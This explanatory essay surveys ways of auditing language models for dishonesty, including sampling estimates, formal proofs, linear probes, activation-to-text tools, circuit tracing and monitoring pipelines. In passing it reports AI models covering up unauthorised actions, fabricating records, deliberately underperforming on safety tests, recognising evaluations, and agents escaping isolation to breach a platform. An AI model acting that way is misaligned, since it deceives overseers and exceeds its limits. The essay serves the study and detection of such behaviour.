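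Pooling graphs from a random sample of answers can help researchers estimate how often a model uses mechanisms they haven't seen. Suppose they group 299 graphs by mechanism, and 12 of the groups contain only one graph. An estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the share of answers that use a mechanism missing from the sample at about 12/299, or 4%. If all the groups look honest, any undiscovered dishonesty is probably in that 4% or in graphs that readers have misunderstood. Researchers would have to sample more answers to narrow it down.

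The estimate depends heavily on how researchers form the groups. Birardi and Paulo assign features to groups by explicit thresholds, so other researchers can check why a feature is in its group. But their method groups features within a graph, and grouping whole graphs is harder because active features change with wording. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) rephrased sentences for five model families and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For the Gemma 2 transcoders, the overlap averaged 0.57 (roughly 14 of the 20 features shared) when they replaced one word with a synonym, and 0.31 (roughly 9 shared) when a language model rewrote the sentence.

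Some of that change may be real, since the models sometimes responded differently to the new wording. But feature splitting would probably also separate some graphs that belong together, making the unseen share look too large. Grouping graphs that don't belong together is more dangerous, because if a dishonest graph shares most of its features with a large honest group, a reader who checks only a few graphs in that group will probably miss it.

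### Proving something about every prompt

No random sample of answers, however large, can support the claim that a model never lies. If a sample of n answers contains no lies, the 95% upper bound on the model's rate of lying is still about 3/n. The claim needs an argument that is based on the model's weights and covers untried prompts.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, built such arguments for very small models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation of the model into a program that takes the weights and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The head gives each number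 about 3.4 times as much attention as the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

These models have only 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. Understanding the mechanism permits a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on certain simple inputs, containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. Checking the simple inputs takes about four million times less computation and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

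Even shorter proofs replace more of the checking with the explanation, and they have to assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes whatever values would hurt accuracy most. The best of the tabulated shorter proofs guarantees an average of only 70% accuracy, and some guarantee almost nothing. The real errors in the approximations were small, but the proofs couldn't rule out that these errors add up in the worst possible way. This is likely to be a much greater problem in a model with dozens of layers.

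Even the 95.3% figure is a claim about a rate, since it allows errors on up to 4.7% of inputs. It is certain, whereas a sampling result would hold only with 95% confidence. A claim about every input would need a guarantee of 100%.

Later work extended formal guarantees to other networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably agree with the full network for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. They tested the method on standard vision models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this method and Gross and colleagues' approach still work only on small models, because the proofs are hard to scale.

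In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied larger models by accepting weaker guarantees. They used two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Among other things, they checked whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the numbers that encode the prompt shift slightly. The shifts they consider typical are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing a word. Beyond the first layer, they estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety margin, so the guarantee there isn't a pure proof. Each example took about 45 minutes on the larger model.

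Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads together on 60 sentences. Even within these small neighbourhoods, they could guarantee the behaviour for only one sentence at the smallest shift and for none at larger shifts.

Ladner and Althoff apply formal methods to transcoders and other substitutes that researchers use to interpret a model. They bound how far a substitute can diverge from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms, but their tools can only do this one layer at a time, not yet for a whole language model. At one layer of GPT-2, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would remain in the top 20, even after retraining the substitute to be easier to verify.

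A partial proof could still greatly reduce the number of answers that need to be sampled. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the reduction for ordinary software. If a proof rules out failures everywhere except in a region containing a share w of the inputs, testers need to sample only from that region, and the number of tests falls by a factor of 1/w. Suppose researchers could prove a model honest on 99% of prompts and wanted to show that its overall rate of dishonesty is below 0.01%. They would only have to show that the rate in the remaining 1% is below 1%, which takes 299 clean answers instead of 29,956.

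Nobody has proved that a chatbot is honest on 99% of its prompts, partly because of the scale and partly because a proof needs a formal definition of success. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the input determines the right output, but whether an answer is honest depends on what the model represents as true, and researchers have no formula for extracting that from the weights. They could try to prove a more precise claim, such as that "known answer" features above a certain level always switch off the "can't answer" features. But a model could meet that condition on every prompt and still lie about which sport Michael Jordan played.

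## Using circuits to check methods that run on every answer

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot is honest, and tracing enough random answers could take years. It is more practical to run a detector that needs little compute on every answer and use circuit tracing to check a random sample of its verdicts. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling.

### An audit of 100,000 answers

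Suppose a detector screens 100,000 answers and flags 2,000 as possibly dishonest. Researchers trace 100 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and judge 40 dishonest. They also trace 300 random answers from the 98,000 that the detector did not flag, and find none dishonest.

The estimate for the flagged answers is

2,000 × 40/100 = 800 dishonest answers,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 600 to 1,000. For the other answers the best estimate is zero, but 300 clean traces only rule out rates above about 1%, which allows up to

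98,000 × 0.0099 ≈ 970 dishonest answers.

So the answers that the detector passed could contain more lies than the ones it flagged. The detector caught every lie if the answers it passed contain none, but only 45% (800 of 1,770) if they contain 970.

If the researchers had traced 400 random answers without a detector, they would probably have found about three dishonest ones, which would be consistent with anywhere from about 150 to 2,200 in the whole set. With the detector, the range is about 600 to nearly 2,000. The detector therefore raises the minimum a lot but barely lowers the maximum, which is the number needed to certify honesty. It also gives the researchers 40 dishonest answers to study instead of three.

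Most further traces would have to go to the unflagged answers. Reducing the 970 to 100 would take about 2,900 clean traces in all. Researchers could concentrate on answers that scored just below the detector's threshold, but this wouldn't help with a type of lie that the detector can't recognise, because those lies could have any score.

All of these figures assume that tracing is more reliable than the detector. If tracing identifies only half of the dishonest answers, the limit for the unflagged ones doubles to about 1,950. The estimate of 800 could also be too high. If tracing identifies every dishonest answer but also labels 20% of the honest flagged answers as dishonest, only about 25 of the 40 answers it labeled dishonest really are, and the estimate for all 2,000 falls to 500.

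Untraceable answers add to the uncertainty. If researchers get a satisfactory graph for only 75 of the 300 unflagged answers, and all 75 look honest, the limit rises to about 3,800. That limit holds only if the untraceable answers are no more likely to be dishonest than the traceable ones.

OpenAI already monitors its agents in a similar way, although the later stages examine transcripts and logs instead of circuits. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which probes of the model's internal activity flag cases, a language model reviews them, and an investigative agent examines the ones that still look suspicious. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the language model also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI does this because it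 is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the most sensitive activity, including the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models, goes straight to the language model.

In the example, 5% of the unflagged answers would be 4,900. If a perfect reviewer found nothing wrong with them, the limit would fall from 970 to about 60. But a reviewer that reads text is likely to do worst on lies that leave no sign in the text, which are the main reason to look inside the model.

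### Probes

The cheapest detector is a linear probe, which looks for one direction in the model's internal activity. In the simplest version, researchers average the activity over many deceptive answers and subtract the average over honest ones. The difference, w, gives every new answer a score:

score = w · x,

where x is the model's activity at a chosen layer while it writes the answer. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layperson's guide to the field, calls this "the dumbest possible technique". It also says that when researchers tried to use maps of features for tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally failed to beat simpler methods.

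In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained some linear probes on examples in which a model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, and others on simple role-play. They tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. With the threshold set so that their probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

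If 1,000 of 100,000 answers are dishonest, a probe that catches 95% of them would flag 950, along with 990 honest answers. About half of its flags would be correct, much as in the worked example. The probe would miss only 50 dishonest answers, but tracing 300 unflagged answers could not confirm this. The sample would contain no dishonest answers 86% of the time if the probe had missed 50, and 22% of the time if it had missed 500.

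Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not good enough to be a robust defence. Other results are also mixed. *Circuit Tracing for the Rest of Us*, a personal blog post, reports that probes for deliberate underperformance were 90% to 96% accurate on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*, a LessWrong post, describes probes that performed worse on larger models, harder tasks and models trained to misbehave.

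A probe learns whatever separates the deceptive examples in its training data from the honest ones, and that may not be dishonesty. If every deceptive example contains an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect only the instruction. The blog post's probes could detect that a model was underperforming and show which layer had the strongest signal, but not how the model got from the prompt to the bad answer. Tracing could show this. If researchers trace some flagged answers and find that the signal comes from a villain's lines in a story the user asked for, they know that those flags are false alarms and that the training data needs similar stories.

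### Turning internal activity into text

A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool whose output is more open-ended. It starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity closely matches the original.

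The reward encourages informative descriptions, but it doesn't directly require them to be true or even readable. In principle, training could produce a private code between the two copies, in which a misleading sentence helps rebuild the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

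In one test, Opus 4.6 could have avoided a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. It refused and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool's description of the model's internal activity included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The tool's measure of test awareness was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned being tested.

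To judge honesty, a developer could search the descriptions for signs that the model represents the situation as a test or its own answer as false. This would take more compute than using a probe, since a language model has to write each description. A plausible description could still be wrong, so researchers could check it by looking for the corresponding features in a circuit and suppressing them. If the description mentions a test but suppressing the test-related features changes nothing, either the model's awareness of the test doesn't affect the answer or the researchers have found the wrong features.

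### Circuits as an automatic detector

Tracing could also become part of the screen itself. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a detector for written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, the detector picks the tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It traces a small circuit from these tokens, and a neural network condenses the circuit into a list of numbers. The detector then builds two graphs of how the sentences relate, one from the circuits and one from the model's overall activity while writing them. The more the two graphs differ, the more likely the detector is to call the reasoning unfaithful.

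Choosing tokens this way cut the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69%. An earlier circuit-based classifier, which traces every token, ran out of memory on two of the four test sets.

The new detector agreed with human labels of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. The circuits therefore seem to add information, but not enough for screening. If the detector correctly classified 78% of both faithful and unfaithful cases, and 1% of 100,000 cases were unfaithful, it would flag about 22,600 cases, of which only 780 would be unfaithful. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects.

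Unfaithful reasoning also differs from a dishonest answer, because a model can give an answer that it represents as true and then invent a justification for it.

### Asking again without the pressure

Researchers can also screen answers without looking inside the model. *The MASK Benchmark* compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Researchers could use the same comparison as a simple screen by asking each question again without whatever might have given the model a reason to lie, then flagging the first answer if the two conflict.

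Smaller models often fail this test. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* reports MASK honesty scores between 19 and 27 out of 100 for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also reports the effect of pushing the models' activations towards directions that separate honest from dishonest examples, much like the direction a probe reads. Spreading the push over many layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8 to 38.0, but pushing at a single layer made two Qwen models slightly less honest. A direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest text therefore does not necessarily control honesty.

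Asking again works best for questions with short, definite answers, and a model that lies consistently will pass the check. Two answers can also conflict for an innocent reason, such as an instruction to play a character.

Because this method uses different evidence from a probe, running both can help estimate how many lies each misses. Suppose asking again exposes 500 lies, and the probe had already flagged 400 of them. That suggests the probe catches about 80% of lies, so if it has flagged 800 real lies, there are probably about 1,000 in total. This estimate will be too low if the same lies tend to escape both methods. A lie that the model tells consistently and out of habit might escape both, because it would produce no contradiction and perhaps little of the activity that the probe detects.

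### The shortage of known lies

To test a detector, researchers need answers they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers lack such examples of strategic deception. When a model lies because the prompt told it to, it may only be following instructions. When it says something false on its own, it may be mistaken. If researchers train a model to lie, they know that it lies, but the mechanism may differ from one that emerges in ordinary training. A probe could therefore catch 99% of the lies in a test set and still miss most strategic deception.

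One reply is that trained examples are still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Agents with the text-translation tool did better than those without it, sometimes even when they had no access to the model's training data. Failure on such a benchmark would be a clear warning about a method, even though success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on other models.

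Another reply is that real examples have become less scarce since 2025. Anthropic's interpretability team mentions in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests in which models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Files and logs can establish that the model's report was false in such cases, but not whether the model represented it as false, so some room for error remains.

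Researchers can also test monitors on recorded incidents. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Diario TI reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform on kinds of incidents OpenAI hasn't seen.

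Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered several workarounds and judged them valuable but insufficient on their own. Their judgment still seems right for rare strategic lies, but less so for agents' false reports about their own work, because researchers can often check those reports against the facts.

The shortage of known lies also makes it hard to test whether tracing is more accurate than a detector, because a blind comparison between graph readers and a detector would need known lies too. Probes have a measured detection rate on at least some sets of lies, but Lindsey and colleagues report none for their graphs. The results from Shen and colleagues don't show which is more accurate either, because people assigned the labels using visible signs in the reasoning. If a detector found a hidden problem those people had overlooked, it would be marked wrong.

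Tracing has an advantage when it can identify a specific mechanism. Suppose a model reports that its code passed a test, and the probe flags the report. Researchers find features representing a failed test and others that lead the model to report success. When they suppress the second group, the model reports that the test failed, which matches the logs. Few people would doubt that the original report was dishonest. For an unflagged answer that looks normal, there may be no suspicious step to suppress. Tracing is therefore probably better at confirming lies than at ruling them out, but the audit's largest uncertainty is about answers in which nobody has found a lie.

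### How much weight a safety case can give the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues expected a clean result from their methods to contribute only a "very modest update" to such an argument, but they were optimistic that better tools would provide the stronger evidence needed.

By December 2026, according to Lindsey, the same team had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text reveals less. Tools that translate internal activity into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

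OpenAI measures alignment mainly through behaviour, using fixed tests, observations of models at work, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It plans to make the results of those searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. But it acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that models may recognise tests. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a stronger case for examining a model's internals, arguing that methods that use only a model's output can't detect knowledge that the model has but doesn't express.

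Researchers who agree on studying a model's internals still disagree about how much they need to understand. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with testable results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated. Anthropic could learn whether good behaviour depended on that recognition without understanding the whole model. By this standard, circuit tracing should be compared with probes and behavioural tests on how many known lies each catches for the effort it takes, and so far it hasn't been shown to do better.

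The argument for fuller understanding is that it could reveal lies nobody knows to look for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to the field's original hope that reverse-engineering models would reveal problems before they appear in use. A probe can't easily do this, because researchers have to decide what it should detect. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) expected that coming up with the right hypothesis would often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable.

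Full understanding may also be more attainable than it seemed. testingthewaters cites a finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. But a lie could depend on the activations that matter least on average. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. People may be especially likely to trust an explanation too much when it is nearly complete.

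In an audit, the two approaches can help each other. Lindsey and colleagues note that simpler tools, such as linear probes, may be enough to test a hypothesis once researchers have one. If tracing a few dishonest reports reveals a feature for "the user can't check this", researchers could train a probe to detect that feature and run the probe on the 98,000 answers that the first detector passed.
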